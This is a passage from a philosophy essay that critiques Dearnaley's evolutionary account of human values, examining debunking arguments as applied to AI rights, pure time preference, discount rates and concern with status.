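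Dearnaley mostly describes what people value, but in one place uses evolutionary fitness to support advice. Dearnaley argues that moral intuitions evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures, so applying them to AI systems is maladaptive, and giving rights to a powerful AI could lead to human extinction. A reader objected that this was a moral prescription in disguise. Dearnaley answered that it was practical advice for anyone who doesn't want everyone to die. It may be sound as practical advice, but then it depends on the wish to avoid extinction and on the size of the danger. The claim that giving AI rights lowers fitness adds nothing to the case, since contraception also lowers fitness and most people don't consider that a reason to avoid it.

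Debunking a want doesn't show that the person lacks it. Suppose evolutionary theory and a person's choices together lead a learner to a 90 percent probability that the person wants to outrank a colleague. A debunking argument gives the learner no reason to lower this number, because it concerns whether outranking the colleague is worthwhile. If anything, a good evolutionary explanation makes it more likely that the person really has the want.

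### Pure time preference and status

Robson and Robalino trace a discount rate of 3.5 percent a year to population growth. At that rate, a year of good health two decades from now counts for half as much as one today. If value consists in evolved preferences that most people share, it may include some impatience but is unlikely to include this particular rate, because people's discount rates differ so much. People might agree that a good meal today is better than the same meal in a year, but disagree about whether it is better than two such meals in a year. A person whose impatience leaves them poor in old age could also ask Dearnaley's AI to treat that impatience like the love of sugar.

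A debunker would argue that selection would have favoured impatience even if every year of life mattered equally, because children born earlier can have children of their own sooner. The feeling that later years matter less would then be no evidence that they do. In *The Point of View of the Universe*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer agree with philosophers who consider pure time preference irrational. But selection also explains why people care about their own future at all, so this argument alone can't justify keeping that concern while dropping the impatience.

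The case for treating all times alike needs another argument, such as that a toothache next year will hurt just as much as one now. Against this, the philosopher Derek Parfit held that being the same person over time consists only in having connected experiences, and argued that a young person might therefore rationally care less about a distant future self. Crisp replies that someone who accepts this view of identity can still give every part of their life equal weight. Neither the toothache argument nor Parfit's depends on how impatience evolved.

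A concern with status is probably an adaptation, so it would also count as a human value on Dearnaley's definition. The definition doesn't determine who should have the higher rank, although shared intuitions about fairness would rule out some ways of getting it. Debunking is stronger here than against impatience, if it targets a belief about who matters. Suppose two colleagues each believe that their own promotion is objectively more important than the other's. They can't both be right, but selection would have inclined each of them to believe it, so both intuitions are poor evidence.

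If each colleague simply wants the promotion, neither is mistaken, so there is no error to debunk. A system that serves both should record two real wants that it can't satisfy together. It would need a principle of fairness to choose between them, and a debunker could question that principle's origin too.
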